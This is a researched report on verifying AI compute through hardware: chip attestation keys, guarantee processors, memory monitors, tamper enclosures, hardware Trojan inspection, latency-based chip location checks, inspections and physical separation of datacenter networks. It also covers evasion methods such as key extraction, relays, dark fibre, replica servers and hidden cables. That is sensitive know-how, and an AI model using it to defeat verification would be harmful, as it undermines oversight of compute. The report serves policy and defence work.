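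The key must also stay secret as long as the chip is in use. Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem for chips that report on themselves to be that someone could extract the private key, and they doubt that existing chips can withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Revoking a stolen key helps only if someone discovers the theft. Researchers with physical access have broken commercial trusted execution environments, and Intel and AMD have replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. A cloud customer may accept that limit, because a cloud provider would risk its business by attacking its own machines. Under a treaty, the prover has physical access to the chips every day and may have a strong motive to attack them.

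Attestation is more convincing when the verifier and the chip vendor are on the same side. US officials could use NVIDIA's signatures to check American developers, or to check chips that NVIDIA has exported. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that better hardware verification would let the United States export AI chips more freely while keeping guarantees about their use. Foreign buyers would still have to accept an American root of trust, but they might do so to get the chips.

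### Guarantee processors

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a component designed for verification from the start. This component would include a secure "guarantee processor" that monitors or controls an AI chip, along with protection against tampering. Both sides could examine the processor's design. The designers call the proposal flexible because both sides could later agree on new rules without replacing the chip.

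A guarantee processor's location determines which data it can monitor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares several locations. NVIDIA GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small control processors each, and one of these might serve as the guarantee processor after a firmware update. It would be close to the computation, but the chip's vendor would still have made it. A processor in the network card could monitor the data the chip exchanges with other machines and read the chip's memory directly. But the eight GPUs in one of the pod's machines exchange data over the scale-up network, so the card would miss most of the traffic within the machine unless it also read their memory.

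Scher and Thiergart suggest that such a processor could save snapshots of its chip's memory for comparison with the declared workload, and could control which other chips that chip may communicate with. In the company's pod, the processors could let each GPU exchange data only with the seven others in its machine. The pod could then still serve separate copies of a model but could not train one model across all its machines. An operator whose model is too large for one machine would have to ask for a setting that lets more GPUs communicate.

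A processor that can block communication can also disable the pod. *Technical Options* warns that an attacker who took over a guarantee processor might sabotage the chip that processor controls. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that the verifier alone could not shut down a rival's datacenter. A processor that only signed observations would carry less of this risk, but could not stop a forbidden run in progress.

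*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents the guarantee processor as a research programme. It suggests starting points such as the open-source root-of-trust designs OpenTitan and Caliptra, and the attestation features of existing chips. It recommends designs that operators could retrofit to current AI servers. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed the design and manufacture of suitable intercepting devices as open problems. They noted that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

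Wang et al. (2025) built a prototype for a related purpose, protecting a customer's data from the machine's operator. Their system, ccAI, adds confidential computing to an AI accelerator by processing the packets that travel between it and the server's CPU. This suggests that engineers can put security functions on this path without redesigning the accelerator. But a guarantee processor would also have to analyse the work well enough to recognise a forbidden job, which is harder.

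### A monitor beneath the memory

AI chips keep weights and working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor in the same package. *Guaranteeable Memory*, a 2025 workshop paper by Petrie, proposes placing a small open-source chip, called a "guarantee chiplet", beneath these stacks. Because the processor has to fetch its data and instructions from memory, the chiplet could observe them directly without relying on the processor's reports.

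The chiplet could attest to snapshots of the memory, to the instructions the GPU received, or to the results of random checks on the declared work. These checks require little computation because most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns by the standard method takes a trillion multiplications, but recomputing one entry of the result takes only 10,000. If the GPU had run a different job, nearly all the entries would be wrong, so a few random checks would reveal the substitution. Traffic that did not belong to any declared calculation would also be suspicious.

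The chiplet would miss some data, because intermediate results can stay in the processor's own small, fast memory and never reach the HBM. The B200 also has eight HBM stacks, so a monitor under just one would see only part of the data, and monitors under all of them would have to combine their observations. A B200 can move about 8 terabytes per second to and from memory, far more than anyone could store for later inspection, so the chiplet would have to select samples and check them on the spot.

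Petrie's proposal is for attesting to work, but a component beneath the memory could in principle also enforce rules by withholding data. *Technical Options* describes the memory as a promising place for a guarantee processor, partly because all leading AI chips use HBM and few companies can make it. Removing the monitor would require taking apart the chip's package and replacing a part that is very hard to manufacture.

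Petrie describes a design but reports no prototype. According to *Technical Options*, current HBM has little or no processor capacity that engineers could reprogram for this purpose. The next generation, HBM4, may make room for it. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that HBM4 will allow custom circuits in the bottom layer of each stack, and that OpenAI, NVIDIA and AMD are among the companies planning to use them. The company could not add the chiplet to GPUs it already owns, so the scheme would cover only new chips. Both sides would also have to trust the memory makers, nearly all of which are South Korean or American.

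### Tamper-evident enclosures

An enclosure detects attempts to open the hardware, which protects whatever else the verifier has installed inside, but it doesn't observe the computation. It can also penalize tampering by erasing the chip's keys or, in the version of FlexHEG that Scher and Thiergart describe, by destroying the chip.

Banks and certificate authorities already use tamper detection to protect small devices. Hardware security modules, which store valuable cryptographic keys, must detect tampering to meet standards such as FIPS 140-3, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025). Their makers use switches under the lid, light sensors or a fine mesh of wires that an intruder would have to cut. These modules are often no larger than an expansion card, whereas an AI server is much bigger, uses far more power and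 needs openings for cables and cooling.

Radio waves may be better suited to a large case. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a transmitter that sends a signal through the inside of a computer while a receiver measures how the case and components change it. These measurements form a fingerprint of the interior, and a large deviation from the reference fingerprint triggers an alarm. Researchers have tested a prototype on an entire 19-inch server under realistic conditions. Using the method on the pod would require distinguishing an intruder's effect on the signal from the effects of fans, heat and vibration in 32 densely packed machines.

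TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a LessWrong post recruiting engineers to design and prototype them, jonathan h wrote that the company's product prevents even nanometre-scale changes at the chip, and so stops attackers from stealing model weights or disabling the chip's governance functions. This is the developer's own description, and the post includes no results from tests against a skilled attacker.

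According to the abstract of a talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, enclosures have limits when an adversary can study and manipulate the hardware for as long as it likes. Regular inspections would leave less time to attack the installed machines, but a state could still practise on identical enclosures in private. Repairs are also a problem, because staff have to open a machine to replace a failed GPU. Either an inspector would have to be present, or the company would have to remove the whole machine from service and account for its chips.

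### Checking how a chip was made

Guarantee processors and monitoring chiplets are useful only if the factory builds what both sides approved. Each side can read an open-source design, but the finished chip may contain billions of transistors, and a hidden change, called a hardware Trojan, could let it leak a key or sign a false report. Most chip companies have no factories of their own and rely on foundries abroad, according to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST on how parties along the supply chain might work together to insert a Trojan. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* points out that a foreign state could recruit spies in a domestic foundry, so moving production home would not remove the danger.

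*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford survey, covers the threats to chips from design through manufacture and the available countermeasures. It concludes that no single technique protects a chip sufficiently. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) highlights three attacks from the survey, each of which defeats a different kind of inspection.

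Chip designers license many circuit blocks from other companies, and one of these may contain a Trojan. Comparing the finished chip with its design will not reveal the Trojan, because it is in the design too, so reviewers have to find it before production. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) reports that this work still depends on laborious simulation and mathematical checking. Language models can help, but they sometimes invent findings. Ordinary testing offers little protection, because engineers test whether a chip does what it should, and a Trojan can stay inactive until it receives a signal no tester thought to send.

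A saboteur at the foundry could instead change the doping (chemical treatment) of a few transistors and leave the wiring as designed. Reviewers of the design would find nothing wrong, and an image of the wiring would look normal. Someone could also swap the piece of silicon for another during packaging, after an inspector has approved the original. Cankaya and colleagues add that software updates cannot fix any of these flaws once the chips are in use.

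The most thorough inspections involve taking a chip apart layer by layer and comparing it with the design. This destroys the chip, so a verifier can inspect only a sample. Suppose the verifier picks ten of the pod's 256 GPUs at random and the inspection always finds a Trojan if there is one. If half the GPUs contain Trojans, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is over 99.9%. If only three do, the chance is about 11%. Sampling works well against a prover who has to alter many chips to hide a large training run, but it is much less useful to a prover who worries that a foreign supplier has planted a few compromised chips to spy on it.

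Destroying the chip also makes it harder to prove which chip the inspector examined. Participants in *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on Flashbots' forum, point out that a partly destroyed chip may no longer be able to use the secret that identifies it. A dishonest inspector could then claim to have found a Trojan, and the manufacturer would struggle to disprove it. Examining the silicon also cannot show whether someone at the factory kept a copy of the chip's key.

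Ilhan and colleagues therefore argue for several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. In the pod, the components that sign reports or enforce limits would need closer inspection than a fan controller. The survey also recommends that neutral bodies carry out the checks and that manufacturers have ways to share data without exposing trade secrets. Some of the evidence could come from manufacturers' records. *Silicon Provenance* (2026), published by the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, describes a proposal by AMD's Prabhu Jayanna to document where a device came from, how it was built and whether anyone has altered it since. Because the manufacturer writes these records, a verifier would need to compare them with physical samples.

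Cankaya applies the same reasoning to the whole verification system. His design uses seals, signing keys and circuits that identify each chip by tiny manufacturing variations, but never relies on just one of these to catch counterfeits or tampering. If three independent checks each had an even chance of exposing a cheat, the cheat would escape all three only one time in eight. This calculation fails if one secret can defeat several checks. NVIDIA certifies the keys of its GPUs, network cards and switches, so a state that secretly controlled NVIDIA's certificates could forge reports from all of them. Another layer adds protection only if it depends on a different supplier or physical principle. Baker and colleagues therefore combine security features in the chip with separate sensors and taps, and with interviews and whistleblowers, while Cankaya and colleagues record traffic at the datacenter's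 edge with a device that needs no processor trusted by both sides.

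## Verifying where chips are

A valid signature shows that the reply was signed with a GPU's key, but the GPU could be in another building or country. A verifier can limit how far away it could be by timing the reply, because no signal travels faster than light. Most research on this method comes from export control. The United States restricts which countries may receive advanced AI chips, yet *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described a chip's location and owner as unknowable after export. An export official mainly wants to know which country a chip is in, but a verifier checking the company's claim about its pod needs to know which building the chips are in and whether the company has other chips that it never declared.

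Satellite positioning is hard to rely on for locating chips because the signals often cannot get through a datacenter's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Researchers have also faked the signals for about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

### Distance from delay

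The alternative uses landmarks, which are servers in known places that the verifier trusts. A landmark sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. The chip can be no farther away than

d = vt/2,

where t is the round-trip time and v the speed of the signal. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond allows a distance of at most 100 km.

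The true distance is nearly always shorter than the reply time suggests, because cables take indirect routes and packets wait in queues at switches. The chip also needs time to compute its signature, and a millisecond spent on this makes it seem up to 100 km farther away than it is. An unsigned design paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore proposes that each landmark send about 20 challenges and keep only the fastest reply.

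IAPS gives an example, using real internet delays, of a chip in Tokyo whose nearest landmark is in Osaka. The round trip takes 9.33 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka. It therefore can't be in Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km from Osaka. If the chip were in Shanghai, the round trip would take about 48.5 milliseconds and the limit would be 4,848 km. Both cities are within that distance of Osaka, so the verifier couldn't tell which one the chip was in.

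Suppose the company declares that its pod is in Tokyo, and the verifier adds three more landmarks. The delays for these three are invented but plausible.

| Landmark | Fastest round trip | Chip is within | Distance to Tokyo | Distance to Seoul | Distance to Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 400 km | 830 km | 1,360 km |
| Sapporo | 18 ms | 1,800 km | 830 km | 1,360 km | 2,190 km |
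| Fukuoka | 20 ms | 2,000 km | 880 km | 540 km | 880 km |
| Tokyo | 1 ms | 100 km | 0 km | 1,150 km | 1,760 km |

The chip has to be inside all four circles, so a single landmark is enough to rule out a city. The measurements from Osaka and Sapporo each rule out Shanghai. Fukuoka is as far from Shanghai as it is from Tokyo, so a landmark there can't distinguish the two, however fast the network. Only the measurement from Tokyo rules out Seoul, which fits the other three, so one nearby landmark is more useful than several distant ones.

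### Why a relay cannot bring a chip closer

Suppose the company has secretly moved a GPU to Shanghai and left a relay in Tokyo to reply in its place. The relay does not have the GPU's key and cannot reuse an old reply, so it has to forward the challenge to Shanghai and wait for the answer. The path from Osaka through Tokyo to Shanghai is about 2,160 km each way, so the round trip takes at least 21.6 milliseconds, compared with 13.6 over a direct fibre. A detour is never shorter than the direct path, so a relay cannot make the chip seem closer than it is.

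The prover can also delay a reply on purpose, which has the same effect. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) therefore calls round-trip time one-sided evidence. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. IAPS suggests treating a chip as unverified if its reply takes longer than a set cut-off.

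Some location systems give up part of this protection for a more precise answer. They learn from past measurements how far data usually travels in a given time, then estimate the most likely position. A prover can make a chip seem closer than it is by leasing dark fibre, spare cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which a state could easily afford. The prover can also delay its replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites experiments in which attackers shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

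Dark fibre does not break the strict limit, which already assumes a perfectly direct cable, but a faster medium could. A straight radio or laser link between Shanghai and Osaka, at the full speed of light, would take about 9.1 milliseconds for the round trip, slightly less than the 9.33-millisecond reply from a chip that really is in Tokyo. A verifier could guard against this by using the vacuum speed of light in the formula, but the 9.33-millisecond reply would then allow 1,400 km and no longer exclude Shanghai. IAPS expects that chips at their declared sites would often fail to prove their location under this stricter rule, perhaps more than half the time. Landmarks closer to the declared site would reduce the problem.

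These methods locate the signing key, so if the company copies the key out of the GPU, an ordinary computer in Tokyo can sign every challenge on time while the GPU works in Shanghai. A copy might end up in the machine's CPU, because most GPUs rely on it to communicate with landmarks. The unsigned design paper therefore calls for the CPU to pass on the GPU's signed messages without any access to the key.

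In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. Their method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Alpay and Alpay identified GPUs by how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of memory. This pattern stayed almost unchanged during six hours of full load and distinguished two GPUs without error, but the two were different models. The pod's verifier would have to distinguish 256 GPUs of the same model.

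Fingerprinting is also far too slow to give a useful limit on distance. One sweep of a B200's memory took about 2.5 seconds, so a server in the right city could answer the timed signals itself and fetch the fingerprint from a GPU elsewhere.

### From a region to a building

Alpay and Alpay also tested how precisely they could locate rented GPUs over the public internet. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement probes with published positions. With 168 probes, they located a machine with a B200 to within 44 km of the datacenter the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations in the test. The nearest probe received its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which meant the machine was within 79 km of that probe. They located an older V100, which had fewer probes nearby, to within 270 km.

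A 169th probe reported a delay that was physically impossible for its registered position, so its result was discarded. A verifier would therefore have to check where the landmarks are before relying on them. The direction of measurement also mattered. When a machine in Sofia timed its own connections to 30 public servers, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and Reykjavik fitted the measurements as well as Sofia did.

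None of the providers tried to deceive the researchers, and the probes timed the server's network connection rather than a signature from the GPU. The results therefore show how precisely a server can be located over the internet when its operator is honest. Even then, a circle with a radius of 79 km can contain many datacenters. An extra kilometre adds only 0.01 milliseconds to the round trip, so ordinary variations in network delay could easily hide a move across town.

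*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a landmark very close to the chip could locate it much more precisely. For the pod, this could be a sealed device in the same building. But the prover would have physical access to the landmark, and IAPS warns that such landmarks are easier to take over. In a study it cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

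Some owners will not want to reveal even roughly where their chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests letting the protected device time the signals itself and report only that it is in a permitted area. The verifier then has to trust the device's clock and software as well as its key.

### Chips that don't answer

A chip in a crate cannot sign anything, so delay checks work only once the chip is installed and connected to a network (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). They miss shipping and storage, when much of the smuggling happens. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shell companies that import GPUs legally into a third country, relabel them and send them on to China.

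If an installed chip doesn't respond, it is also hard to tell why. Firewalls usually block messages from unknown servers, so the owner has to let the challenges through, and a network fault can stop them at any time. The chip may also have failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, the company would replace about one of its pod's 256 GPUs a year, so if ten stopped responding in a month, that would need an explanation.

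A slow reply doesn't necessarily mean that a chip is far away. According to IAPS, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The unsigned design paper recommends repeating a suspicious measurement over hours or days before accusing anyone. Its design would also require owners to report when they sell a chip or take it out of service.

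Even a patient verifier can't resolve every case remotely. Chips can train a model without an internet connection, so a prover could report ten GPUs as broken, move them to a separate cluster and lose little by keeping them offline. When a chip doesn't respond, the verifier therefore has to demand to see it.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, which would also work for chips in storage. The US export agency would pick serial numbers from a registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Staff would check the chips and send them back, and the owner could borrow replacements in the meantime. But under a treaty between rivals, the owner might not want to reinstall a chip the other side had held for a week.

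### Inspectors, serial numbers and cameras

An inspector can see in person where chips are, rather than inferring it from a delay check. Before a visit, the company would supply a rack map and an inventory with the serial number of every GPU. The inspector would then open a random sample of machines and compare the serial numbers inside with the inventory. Scher and Thiergart note that countries could start such inspections immediately, whereas remote checks probably need more secure chips first. However, remote checks can be much less intrusive.

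Inspectors can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

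Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check people's credentials, look for altered labels and confirm that machines work. Inspectors would first screen chips by serial number, then have powered-on chips sign a challenge with a secret key. A company would have to defeat both the physical inspection and the signature check, because a replica with the right label would lack the key, and a company with a stolen key would still need a convincing machine in the rack.

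Between visits, cameras can show whether anyone removes a machine. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera in another camera's view and giving each one a built-in cryptographic certificate to prove its identity. They also suggest laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so that a fake video would not be enough to hide a removal.

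Where fixed cameras are impractical, an auditor can remotely direct a staff member carrying a camera through the building. The auditor would ask for unplanned actions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code, because AI can now generate convincing video in real time. This costs less than a visit, but the auditor cannot touch the machines.

### Undeclared chips and facilities

Even if all 256 GPUs sign from the right building and inspectors find each one in its rack, the company could own another 256 somewhere else. Each of these checks starts from a list of chips, so it cannot detect chips missing from the list. Traffic recording has the same gap, which Cankaya and colleagues treat as outside the scope of their design.

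Scher and Thiergart would build the list by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret datacenters. Covert sites may be hard to find, and improvements in distributed training could let many small ones train one model together. Chips, however, can be made in only a few places. Inspectors could count them as they leave the factory, then check that each one remains in a monitored place. If the records showed that a country had received 10,000 chips and inspectors could account for only 9,700, the missing 300 would be enough for another pod.

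Existing records fall well short of a full registry. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export filings show how many chips a company has shipped over time, but not where they are now. The general rules do not require inventory logs, although one class of approved datacenters must keep them and report twice a year. A full registry would also need the cooperation of foreign governments and resellers, and it would have to trace chips sold before it began, which may have passed through several owners.

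Chips that a country designs and makes for itself never appear in another country's export records. The unsigned design paper excludes them, which makes sense for a system meant to catch smuggled American chips. A treaty between the United States and China would have to cover them, so each side would need access to the other's factories or some other reliable count of the chips made there.

Avellar and Grunewald recount that the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on listed facilities and failed to detect Iraq's clandestine weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency then began to use a much wider range of information about each state. For AI, this information could include satellite images of large building projects, purchases of power equipment and reports from whistleblowers. Inspectors can sometimes find evidence of a false declaration without a full inventory, for example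 if a building is too small to hold the chips that a company says are inside.

### Location checks in use

NVIDIA has begun to use delay checks. In December 2025, TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional software update that estimates a GPU's location from delays in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The update relies on the GPU's confidential-computing features, and NVIDIA planned to support the Blackwell generation first. The update became part of Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's opt-in monitoring service.

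On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips these providers have and where those chips are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. NVIDIA said that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs (about 390 pods of 256), but this figure doesn't show how often the location estimates are correct.

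Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark estimate is well above IAPS's 2024 figure of less than $1 million over several years for a few dozen landmarks. It corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, although Transformer notes that an early demonstration on H100 chips simply used Google's cloud servers. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the options and found signal-based checks the cheapest, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site summarising an MIT Technology Review article.

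The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, has opposed mandatory location checks. In July 2025, it joined other industry groups in calling the proposed tracking requirements burdensome and asking for a technical review first. In March 2026, it described the requirements as untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the proposal, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put this in writing.

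NVIDIA's rollout makes it harder to argue that the method cannot work. The complaint about testing is stronger, because the published measurements come from small trials with cooperative operators. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate objection, that mandatory location features could give attackers a new way into the chips.

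China's cybersecurity regulator has asked NVIDIA whether location features could serve as backdoors for the United States. NVIDIA denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. A delay check needs neither, but customers still have to install NVIDIA's software and let their chips respond to its servers. Under a treaty, each side could run its own landmarks and time the replies independently. Both sides would still depend on NVIDIA to certify which key belongs to which chip.

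In the United States, the Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, chipmakers would have to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users. The bill does not require delay checks specifically, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed on-site audits and certain certifications by American companies.

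*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause that prohibits interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. The bill could therefore help officials find a diverted chip without requiring chipmakers to disable it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

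The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026, before the Senate had begun debating its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By November, the Senate version included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

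On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators had made few changes to it. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

### What a location says about use

A chip's location does not show what the chip is doing or who is using it. A GPU in Tokyo can sign a challenge on time whether it is serving customers, training a model or sitting idle. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies rent NVIDIA chips in overseas datacenters instead of buying them. A customer in China can train a model on those chips over the internet while they stay where their owner registered them. Congress is considering a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the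 Commerce Department authority over such rentals.

A location check lets a verifier tie each chip on a list to a site that inspectors can visit and monitor. If the company's 256 GPUs are all in one known room, inspectors can trace the cables that leave it, measure its power supply and install recorders on its links.

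## Physical separation of networks

Once inspectors know which room holds the company's 256 GPUs, they can investigate what those GPUs can communicate with. Cables are better evidence of this than packets, because the company can put any address in a packet header but can only send data over cables that exist.

### What the position of a cable shows

Suppose the company owns a second pod in the next room and declares that the two never work on the same job. If both pods are on one network, the verifier has to check the traffic between them or the switch settings, both of which the company controls. If no chain of cables and switches joins the pods, they can't exchange gradients over a wire, and the verifier can establish this without reading any packets.

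Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* applies the same reasoning inside a datacenter. The verifier needs at least one recording device on every path it cares about, so separate cables and switches for each kind of traffic leave fewer paths to cover. Cankaya also considers a wire's location firmer evidence than packet headers. Separation makes recording cheaper too, because some kinds of traffic are orders of magnitude slower than others. A slow recorder is enough for a separate in-band network, but a recorder on a shared network would also have to keep up with the storage traffic.

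The argument holds only if the wiring matches the plan, nobody changes it after the inspection, and data has no other way out, such as a radio signal. Even then, software on any of the pod's 32 machines can pass data between networks, because each machine has ports on the scale-out, storage and management networks. The storage network could carry about 40 times the training traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured between two machines, so the machines could still synchronise a training run if the company removed every scale-out cable.

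A cable labeled "storage" on a wiring plan can still carry other traffic. To work out which machines can reach each other, the verifier has to treat all networks that connect to the same machine as one network. The two pods in the example are separate only if they share no network, not even the one that staff use for repairs.

### Physical and virtual separation

Published designs differ in which networks they keep separate. NVIDIA keeps the scale-out network separate but lets some of the others share equipment, including the storage network in its 72-GPU racks. Nokia's *AI Cluster with Backend, Frontend, and Storage Networks* (2025), a tested template for operators, also gives the scale-out network its own switches, but puts storage on the same switches as the frontend network, which connects the GPU machines to other servers. A verifier can therefore expect to find a separate scale-out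 network more often than a separate storage network. But Cankaya warns that AI datacenters have no standard layout, so inspectors would have to examine each site.

Engineers use software to separate networks that share switches. In a virtual network, the switch assigns each packet to a numbered group and delivers it only to ports in that group. A firewall discards packets that break its rules. These methods work well for separating the traffic of a cloud provider's customers, because a customer can't change the provider's settings.

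The company being verified can change the switches' settings. With a few commands, it could join two virtual networks overnight and divide them again before morning, and the cables would look the same. The verifier could ask the switches to attest to their settings, but it would then have to trust the switch maker and challenge the switches often enough to catch a brief change. In Cankaya's system overview, each side distrusts any information-processing chip that its own country didn't make, even after inspecting it. For most verifiers, that rules out relying on the switches. Physical separation depends on glass and copper cables and the empty space between networks, which inspectors from both sides can examine.

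### Checking the wiring against the plan

The company would first supply a plan listing every port in the pod and both ends of every cable. Inspectors would then trace the cables and check them against the plan.

Random sampling works poorly here because a single undeclared cable running at 400 gigabits per second could connect the pod to another cluster. The pod has about 500 scale-out cables, so inspectors who trace 50 of them have only a 10% chance of finding the undeclared one. To be sure of finding it, they would have to trace all 500, which would take about 42 hours per pod at five minutes per cable. A datacenter with 200,000 GPUs has nearly 800 pods of this size.

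A wall around the pod would reduce inspectors' work, because they would need to know only which cables pass through the wall, not where each cable goes inside. They would still have to look for cables hidden in the floor or a pipe, since an optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick and fits inside almost any solid object.

Unused ports are a risk because anyone could plug a cable into them later. If the company disables them in software, it can also re-enable them. Inspectors could instead remove the optical modules and seal the empty sockets, so that reopening one would leave evidence. They should also remove any Wi-Fi or Bluetooth parts. If the room has no legitimate wireless equipment, any radio signal is suspicious.

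The out-of-band management network is easy to overlook, and Cankaya leaves it out of his diagram of possible recording points for simplicity. A typical port runs at 1 gigabit per second, which is slow for an AI cluster but fast enough to copy out a model with 70 billion one-byte weights in under ten minutes. The simplest remedy is to connect all the management cables to a switch inside the wall and route the switch's only outside link past the same monitored point as the other traffic.

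Cables between two protected rooms also need protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for AI companies that want to withstand attacks by the most capable states. For short connections between rooms, it calls for protected cable runs that meet a US government standard for secure communications. Inspectors could seal such a run and check it for openings, which is easier than searching for a splice in an ordinary cable tray.

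Even a perfect cable survey would miss a transmitter inside a server. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes several levels of inspection. An external check is quick enough to cover most pods. Opening a server takes it out of service but can reveal an undeclared disk or antenna. X-rays can show differences from a known good part, and destructive analysis in a laboratory is the most thorough option. The post describes it as uncertain whether even laboratory analysis would favour the inspector over a state that had hidden a device during manufacture.

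### Keeping the wiring unchanged

An inspection shows only how the datacenter is wired that day, and a technician can add a cable in seconds. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of who enters the datacenter, which devices they touch, the cabling of the verifier's equipment and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would check random samples of other components, such as seals and fibre splitters. He doubts that seals and cameras alone can stop a highly capable state, so he assumes that physical monitoring would continue for as long as the system is in use, possibly by guards from several backgrounds.

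Monitoring is hardest during repairs. A replacement network card might have an extra port, and a discarded disk might hold the weights of a model trained in secret. The two sides could agree on a stock of inspected spare parts, record each swap and keep removed parts on site until someone has erased or destroyed them. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least two people to be present in the most sensitive areas. Under a treaty, each side could supply one.

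Rules for secret facilities protect an owner from outsiders, so they can't be used without changes for verification, where outsiders check the owner. For example, the SL5 draft makes the company's own chief security officer or site manager responsible for approving the building, but in a verification scheme that person works for the party being checked.

### Isolated clusters

An isolated cluster connects to the outside world only through points that the verifier monitors, so the verifier can concentrate on the boundary instead of the internal wiring. Cankaya notes that only a few fibres leave a typical datacenter building, however complicated the networks on either side are. In theory, a perfect record of everything crossing these fibres would make recorders inside the building unnecessary, since every instruction and result has to pass through them. Cankaya and colleagues design recording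 devices for such a boundary.

The two sides have to agree on how much equipment to put inside the boundary. For serving models, Cankaya suggests single pods of a few hundred chips. The boundary would then contain all the chips that hold parts of one model and the cached results they share, so only slower traffic would cross it. Single pods don't suit the many operators that use some machines to read prompts and others to write answers, with fast links between them, so MIRI sometimes counts a pair of pods as the smallest practical unit. For training, the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster.

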